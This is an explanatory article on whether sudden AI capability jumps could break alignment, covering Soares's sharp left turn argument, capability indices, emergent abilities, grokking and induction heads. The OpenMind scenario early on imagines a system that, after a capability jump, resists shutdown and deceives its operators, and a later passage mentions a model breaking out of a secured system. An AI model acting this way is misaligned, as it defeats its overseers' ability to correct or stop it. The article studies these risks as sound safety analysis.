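# Sudden capability gains and the breakdown of AI alignment

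## What is the claim, and what counts as a sudden jump?

A sudden capability gain is an abrupt improvement in what an AI system can do. AI alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. One argument for catastrophic risk from AI is that sudden capability gains could break alignment. Developers learn how to align AI systems by testing methods on the systems they already have. If a later system becomes far more capable within a short period, those methods may stop working, and there may not be time to notice and fix the problem before the system does serious damage.

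The best-known version of the argument is a 2022 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which he predicted a "sharp left turn". People have argued ever since about whether modern AI improves in jumps and whether alignment would fail if it did.

### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far beyond its training, meaning that it performs well on problems quite unlike the ones it practised on. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly, probably without any training aimed at those feats. Its capabilities "leap forward", and "in the same stroke" its alignment proves to have been shallow. (The analogy that moves him is human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception.)

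He illustrates the claim with a fictional lab, OpenMind. Its engineers train AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds, and find that the systems readily pursue objectives described in plain English. The engineers train the systems to let characters designated as operators remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. They also train the systems not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for keeping side effects low, and drill them on moral dilemmas, which the systems learn to answer as well as any other question. The engineers conclude that alignment was easy.

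Then one system's capabilities jump suddenly. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works, but the shutdown training no longer does. The system starts trying to avoid shutdown, and deceives its operators when deception helps.

Soares explains why one lesson would survive and the other would not by describing capability as an attractor, a state that systems move towards from many starting points. Very different training tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, and a simple logical structure underlies those habits, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every sum about apples. But the attractor has "a free parameter", which is whatever the system is optimising for. Accurate thinking serves almost any goal, so becoming more competent does not pull the system's goal towards the one the developers had in mind,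 and Soares sees no second attractor that would.

Soares also thinks competence works against some kinds of training. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it cannot pursue the goal once someone has switched it off. A trained reflex to accept shutdown then conflicts with the system's reasoning, and Soares expects the reasoning to override the reflex. In his next post, he lists two separate problems: alignment does not generalise as well as capability at the turn, and the turn is likely to break alignment properties that the system already had. These problems call for different remedies. More training might extend a trained tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, to new situations that it fails to cover. It is less clear that more of the same training would preserve a tendency that the system's new abilities undermine.

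Soares has in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous. He accepts that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and each improved version does the same, is one route to a sharp left turn, but he does not consider it necessary. He points out that humans far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to rewrite their own minds.

Soares says that the essay states this position more than it defends it, and the position is hard to test. He discounts in advance the finding that language models answer moral questions well, since OpenMind's systems did that too. He concedes that people who doubt him now are likely to keep doubting until it is too late. A technical understanding of how intelligence works could change his mind, and so might seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, though he cannot specify those thresholds in advance. He also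 doesn't say how long the turn would take, so "quickly" could mean an afternoon of training or two years of product releases. People disagree about whether the argument needs an abrupt turn at all.

### How a model gets its abilities

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers begin with pretraining. The network processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The pretraining loss is its average error over N tokens:

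loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token, given the tokens before it)

A network that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so here it would be 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore the same quantity as the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, presents this stage of training as the source of the intelligence. He describes it as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data, and describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the result.

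Loss falls in an unusually regular way. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020, as the software podcast CoRecursive recounts, that it follows a power law in computing power, data and number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in compute, with enough data and parameters to match, shrinks the loss by about the same proportion. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A developer can use them to predict a model's loss before training it, but not which abilities will appear at which loss.

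Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says post-training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Skills and dispositions therefore come partly from the same process, and changing that process can change both at once.

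In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It had used reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Two gauges of capability

Pretraining loss takes no account of post-training, so researchers also need measures of the finished model. A capability index condenses many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which borrows its statistics from the design of school exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics tests. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

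σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting all the results together yields an ability for every model, including models that never took the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a gap of ten points means something only beside other gaps. Since the first reasoning models, Epoch AI calculates, the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

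The time horizon has more natural units. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

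GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure describes how hard a task the model can manage; agents typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do. It doesn't apply to every two-hour job, because METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

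### Four things people call sudden

A *step* is a one-off rise well above the earlier trend, after which the old rate may resume. A *kink* is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with no break in level. The two can happen together, as they seem to have done with reasoning models. Epoch AI found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast on three measures. A step would give safety researchers a model much stronger than any they have tested. A kink might not produce any model that looks alarming on its own, but it would leave researchers less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

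Growth can also be *smooth but fast*. According to METR (2026), the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and every 130.8 days in the data from 2023 onwards. The difference between those figures may also indicate a kink. At the quicker rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year without any break. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it looks almost vertical on an ordinary scale because each doubling adds as much as all the progress before it.

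The remaining case is a *smooth rise that crosses a threshold* with large consequences. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where models "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" and much harder coding problems open up. Neither model was a jump on the ECI. GPT-5.2 scored 153 when Epoch AI's trend line through record-setting models was at 155, and Opus 4.5 scored 150 when the line was at 154. But the work a programmer could hand over changed abruptly. A dangerous ability might arrive the same way, if one model is slightly too weak to break out of a secured computer system and the next is just strong enough.

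### The axis and the measure

Whether a capability curve has a step or a kink depends on what the horizontal axis measures. A skill may appear within a small fraction of a training run, which is abrupt in training steps, but customers who use only the finished model will never see it happen. Smooth progress inside a lab reaches the public in jumps because companies release models one at a time.

Whether progress looks sudden can also depend on whether it is plotted against compute or calendar time. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plotted the figures against release date and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum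 LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within months.

If so, plotting against compute should remove some of the kink, since larger training runs would be producing the lower losses that scaling laws predict. The part that came from better methods would remain, because those methods reduce the loss for a given amount of compute. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, without claiming to know that it is true. Even if it is true, safety researchers had the same few months to prepare.

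The choice of vertical axis matters as much, because a large jump in capability scores can be almost invisible in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, released eleven months apart, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's own table lists the scores as 129 and 147, a gap equal to about three years of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

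Epoch AI examined four measures of finished models and found that three accelerated. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows a model five attempts at working code and no outside tools. The other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than it looks. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration there.

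Some of the disagreement comes from the curve-fitting. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted two straight segments to the ECI and required them to meet, which allows a change in slope but rules out a jump. It put the break on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, with the rate rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. Requiring the segments to meet may place the break too early if scores actually jumped. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, it found a jump.

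The date of the jump also depends on which company is measured. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer separated the ECI by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, a change of similar size. On this reading, each acceleration at the frontier came from the company leading at the time rather than from the industry as a whole.

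### Months ahead of trend

Points on an index and hours on a time horizon do not compare directly, but both convert into time. Take the trend as it stood before a model appeared, and ask how long the old rate would have needed to reach the model's score:

months ahead = 12 × (model's score − trend value on its release date) ÷ (trend's rise per year)

If an index has been rising by 12 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above the trend line, the model is six months ahead of trend. If the index had been rising by only 6 points a year, the same gap would put the model twelve months ahead, so a lead in points means little unless the trend's yearly rate is also given. For time horizons, the calculation uses logarithms. A model with twice the predicted horizon is one doubling time ahead, which is a little over four months at METR's doubling time of 130.8 days.

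Small leads over the trend are normal variation. For a record-setting model released on 9 June 2026, Epoch AI's trend was 162.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 158.9 to 166.9. The trend rises 14 points a year, so the top of that interval is about four months ahead. On that index, a six-month lead would need explaining, but a two-month lead would not.

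## Do abilities appear suddenly as models get larger?

Capability indices and time horizons combine the results of many tests. The argument over sudden gains began with results from single tests, plotted against model size rather than date.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Smaller models score no better than random guessing, but beyond some scale, scores rise well above that level. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this rise. They measured scale mainly by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps of a training run.

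OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on short arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Improvement on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, came only at a much larger scale. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, without the change of architecture they had suggested.

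Some techniques also began to help only once models were large enough. For example, prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer did not beat ordinary prompting until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues did not think an ability always appears at the same model size. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was still near random, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A parameter threshold therefore applies only to one family of models and one way of training them.

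### How a metric can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token of a 10-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰.

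| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors in a typical answer but raises the exact-match score to only 11%. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes only one and a half more errors, yet raises the score to 60%. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get none of a hundred questions right and appear unable to do the task.

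Under the scaling laws, loss per token falls smoothly as models get larger, so the probability of a correct token, e^(−loss), rises smoothly. The probability of getting ten tokens in a row right is roughly that number to the tenth power, which stays near zero for smaller models and then rises steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored by exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

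The same arithmetic makes a well-known example look much less sudden. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last two models also differ thirteenfold in size, with no scores in between to show how steeply accuracy rose.

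Multiple-choice tests create jumps in a different way. A model gets a point if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so a slight shift between two close options can change its score from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case. If a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, a pass mark anywhere in its range will make the result jump from 0 to 1. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified. They also produced jumps deliberately. The average error of small image-compression networks improved smoothly, but the networks seemed to learn to reconstruct pictures suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error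 below a cutoff.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were near random. They thought the metric did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks that did not require getting a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. They argue that many reported examples were poor evidence of emergent abilities, but say they are not claiming that language models cannot have such abilities.

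### Thresholds under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some thresholds remain even with a continuous metric, so the choice of metric can't explain all of them. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size.

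On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense inference, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Two were collections of exam questions, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. The others were GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and its Chinese translation. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion started to improve at about the same loss, which suggests that size matters mostly because it lowers the loss.

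Du and colleagues also tried two continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. But the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better, improved before the threshold, apparently as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict.

But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5, while one that ignores the question and gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and the models got there only after passing the threshold. They suspect that the same problem affects one of the mirage paper's tests, in which a jump in the performance of Google's LaMDA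 models disappeared under the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat uninformed guessing, though they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the score.

This is good evidence that some abilities start to improve only below a certain loss. It is not evidence that they appear suddenly, because scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. That number does not carry over to other models, since loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens. The finding also concerns base models, and reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability at nearly the same pretraining loss, as it did between GPT-4o and o3.

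Other thresholds come from a network's structure. Language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the task's difficulty. Scoring the task more generously does not enable a network with too few layers to solve it. The task is artificial, though, and nobody knows how many useful skills require a minimum number of layers.

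### The luck of the training run

A weakness of most of these graphs is that developers usually train only one model of each size. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data, so training with a different seed produces a different model.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one cluster that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly could not, despite having the same architecture and training data. The two clusters also appeared on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so exact-match scoring had not created them.

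Clusters like these make averages misleading. Suppose a run that learns a skill scores 90% and a run that fails scores 5%, and the share of successful runs rises across five model sizes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in a straight line, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%, even though every individual run scores either 5% or 90%.

A lab that trains one model at each size might instead get scores of 5%, 5%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the skill appears at the third size. With other seeds, it might have seen the jump at the second size or the fifth. Relying on one seed can therefore produce a sharp threshold when only the probability of learning the skill changes with size. Averaging over seeds can also mislead, because it can hide that each model either has the skill or lacks it.

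Both effects appeared in the experiments. In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. In a counting task, scores rose abruptly with size for one random seed and nearly in a straight line for another. Luck did not explain one abrupt change. No seed produced a network that could add the longer numbers until the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the components that let a transformer relate one token to another). Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so someone looking at single runs would have put the threshold too high.

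Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by resetting the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, to random values 80 times. They then retrained each copy on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two clusters, and above 20% all of them did at least as well as guessing. A version three times as large showed no such split in accuracy at 10%.

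The low cluster scored below chance because those copies produced no valid multiple-choice answers. The higher cluster had mainly gained the ability to answer in the required format, and only some of its copies had also recovered knowledge. This is a modest skill, and resetting part of a small model is a rough substitute for training a frontier model from scratch. But the split persisted under a continuous loss. The copies' overall training loss formed a single smooth hump, so it would not have revealed that there were two kinds of model.

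### How abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve

A theory from 2023 explains how both things can be true at once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or does not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, so networks learn them roughly in order of usefulness, and larger networks get further down the list. Finally, the frequency of use follows a power law: the k-th quantum on the list is useful in proportion to

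1 / k^(α + 1)

where α is a positive constant. Once a network has learned the first n quanta, its avoidable loss comes from all the ones it still lacks. Adding up their frequencies gives a total roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

which is itself a power law. If each quantum takes up about the same number of parameters, the loss also falls as a power law in the size of the network, as the scaling laws describe. With α = 0.4, a network that learns ten times as many quanta cuts its avoidable loss to about 40% of what it was.

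Michaud and colleagues built a toy problem to match. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Common subtasks appeared far more often than rare ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, some early in training and some late, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. With α = 0.4, the hundredth subtask appears about 630 times less often than the first, so a network can go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy on it with little change in the average.

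The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across different sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. For a few tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size, as it should if the prediction depends on a single quantum. For most, it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many quanta, but a theory in which everything improves gradually would predict it too. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. The few sharp drops might also have been noise, because the study had only one training run at each size, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues later exposed.

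Later theorists have kept part of this model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law spread of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but its model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel rather than strictly one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model predicts well how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to explain why a larger model gains less when unique training text is scarce. The original model explains how abrupt skills can produce a smooth average, but whether frontier models are really made of quanta is still an open question.

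### Single skills, averages and danger

There is little dispute that single skills can appear abruptly, certainly in toy problems and to some extent in language models, while measures that average over many skills improve smoothly. Some of the remaining dispute is about the word "emergence". For Krakauer and colleagues, a jump in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the scientific sense, which requires the system to reorganise so that a new and simpler description of it works. A safety researcher can set that question aside and ask whether the abrupt gains in single skills or the smooth gains in the average matter.

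When the danger comes from one ability, such as breaking into a secured network, the curve for that ability matters more than the average, which gives little warning. If the quantization model is even roughly right, a language model could, with no visible change in its pretraining loss, fully acquire a skill that seldom helps to predict ordinary text.

The mirage argument is less comforting here than it first seems, because exact match is sometimes the right metric. An attack that needs 50 steps in a row fails if any one of them fails. At 95% reliability per step it works about 8% of the time, at 99% about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. A real attacker can notice mistakes and try again, which softens the curve, but a successful attack does the same harm even if reliability per step rose smoothly. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported Schaeffer's view that the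 mirage result could perhaps settle one worry, about large models with unpredictable abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues' work does offer a better chance of predicting the jump, provided that someone has identified the steps and is measuring them.

The sharp left turn is different because Soares expects many abilities to improve suddenly and together. Such a broad jump should show up in averages such as loss, but loss falls smoothly as models get larger, which is evidence against scale alone causing one. If skills are separate and networks learn them in order of usefulness, a jump this broad would require a network to learn thousands of them at once.

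That reasoning assumes the skills are independent, but Michaud and colleagues think they may form a hierarchy, with some depending on others. One new skill near the base could then improve performance on many tasks at once. Working through a problem in steps is a plausible candidate. Wei and colleagues listed it in 2022 as a prompting technique that helped only in large models, and it later became the defining skill of the reasoning models, which brought the jump in Epoch AI's index.

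## What happens inside a network when an ability appears abruptly in training?

Researchers have studied the inner workings of several small networks that acquired an ability abruptly. In the best-understood cases, they can say which parts formed, in what order, and why the score changed when it did. These experiments follow a single network through training rather than comparing finished networks of different sizes.

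### Grokking

Grokking is an abrupt rise in a network's performance on unseen examples, long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered it in transformers with about 400,000 parameters, which they trained on modular arithmetic. Modular arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 plus 5 is 3.

In their best-known run, the network was trained on division modulo 97, using half of all possible equations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved little until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

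The delay was longer when the network had less training data. On a related task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the equations, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose roughly together.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what one such network had learned, a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800 sums, for thousands of epochs (full passes through the training set).

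The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a clock face with 113 hours, adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other, and the wrapping takes care of itself. To choose an answer to a + b, the network scores every candidate c by

cos(2πk × (a + b − c) / 113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. The number k sets how fast the clock hand turns, and this network used five clocks at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single clock would leave near-ties. With k = 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five clocks count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and that candidate only about 1.4.

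Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. They then measured how well the network would have done at each point in training with only the five frequencies, and how well it would have done on its training sums without them. These measurements divided the run into three stages.

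| Stage | Epochs | Inside the network | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network stores its training sums and does not use the five frequencies | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The clock method forms and gradually takes over the training sums | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Sudden improvement |

The visible jump therefore comes during cleanup, after the general method has formed. The network spent 8,000 epochs building that method. Its test loss stayed flat during that time because the memorised answers, which don't help with unseen sums, still contributed to its output. Cleanup was also gradual, taking 4,600 epochs, about a third of the training up to that point.

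### Two circuits in competition

It may seem odd that training would remove memorised answers that are all correct. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace this to weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction error + (α / 2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, but that normally takes larger parameters. Varma and colleagues compare circuits, meaning the internal mechanisms that produce an answer, by how much confidence they give for a certain size of parameters. They call this efficiency.

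A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general method is equally efficient however many examples there are, so above some critical training set size it is the more efficient of the two. But the network learns the general method more slowly, so it memorises first, and training then gradually weakens the memorising circuit and strengthens the general one.

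This theory made predictions that nobody had tested. If a network has already grokked and then trains only on a set smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient again, and the network should lose the general method. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it "ungrokking". Accuracy on unseen sums fell from 100% to nearly zero when the training set was below a sharp size threshold. As the theory also predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect final accuracy. Near the critical size, a few networks finished with middling accuracy (at least 6 of 200 runs), including one that settled at 83%.

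The theory is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, mildly favours the general circuit even without weight decay.

Cleanup also explains the delay in grokking better than it explains abruptness in general. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both still fell sharply after a number of epochs. These networks had no period of pure memorisation to clean up after, so something else must have made their learning sudden.

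### Induction heads

Language models show a sharp drop of this second kind. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and linked the drop to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned the "Marchetti Quartet" and the word "Marchetti" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Quartet" next.

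This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quartet" is marked as following "Marchetti". The later one, the induction head, attends to a token whose record matches the current token and raises the probability that this token comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including names that never appeared in training.

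Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from the text it has already read, as the difference in loss between the 50th token of a passage and the 500th. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability at the later position. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period.

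Repetition is so common in text that this gain produced a visible bump in the average loss, unlike most gains in a single skill. But some predictions got worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and the models became less able to predict "Potter" there.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token directly, which let one layer do what had required two. One-layer models normally never gain much from context, but they did after this change, and deeper models improved earlier than before. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

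The evidence for large models is weaker because it rests mostly on timing, and Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of those models' training. They acknowledge that a model may be learning to combine its layers in general during this window, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together.

### Why training stalls and then drops

Neither of the two heads is much use without the other, and this is enough to make learning abrupt. Suppose that an ability depends on two parts with strengths a and b, and that the network performs perfectly when a × b = 1. In a simple model, gradient descent changes them as follows:

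rate of change of a = b × (1 − ab)

rate of change of b = a × (1 − ab)

If a and b both start at 0.01, each improves very slowly at first because the other is still nearly useless. Their product is only 0.04 after three units of time, then reaches 0.23 after four, 0.69 after five and 0.94 after six. If b had been fixed at 1 from the start, a would have improved fastest at the beginning and reached about 0.64 after one unit, with no plateau. Smaller starting values would lengthen the plateau but hardly change how long the climb takes.

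The slow stretch lies near a saddle point, which is shaped like a mountain pass, where the ground is almost level and falls away in only a few directions. Training moves slowly across the level part, drops quickly down the slope, and may then reach another level part where a different ability still lacks some of its components. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics and have worked it out for simplified networks. According to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, other networks show similar patterns, but it is not yet clear how far the theory explains how attention heads specialise in realistic transformers.

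*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence in two-layer transformers. Each problem showed the network two labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then a third picture that matched one of them. The network had to give the matching label. The labels changed from problem to problem, so the network could not memorise them. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, because the network had learned only to pick one of the two labels shown. Then it rose abruptly to 99.99%.

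Singh and colleagues repeated the training with some parts of the mechanism fixed in their finished form from the start. They identified three parts that the network has to learn:

- carrying information forward from the previous token
- matching the new picture to an earlier one
- copying the label to the output

When the network had only the copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly, without a plateau. Supplying the first part shortened the transition from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. Each part develops more or less gradually when learned alone, and the loss drops sharply when the network has to learn them together.

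Gradual changes have to multiply to produce an abrupt gain, since adding smooth curves only gives another smooth curve. Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp transition to many heads whose contributions add up. But Singh and colleagues also saw an abrupt transition in networks they trained with only one head in the second layer.

Here the multiplication happens inside the network and the loss itself drops, unlike in the mirage argument about model size, where the multiplication was in the scoring rule.

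### Random arrival times

Other abilities in language models seem to arrive in a similar way. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence of numbers and completing a pattern.

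The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing varied widely from seed to seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the sequence, while all twenty of the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. A seed can therefore determine whether and when a model acquires a skill.

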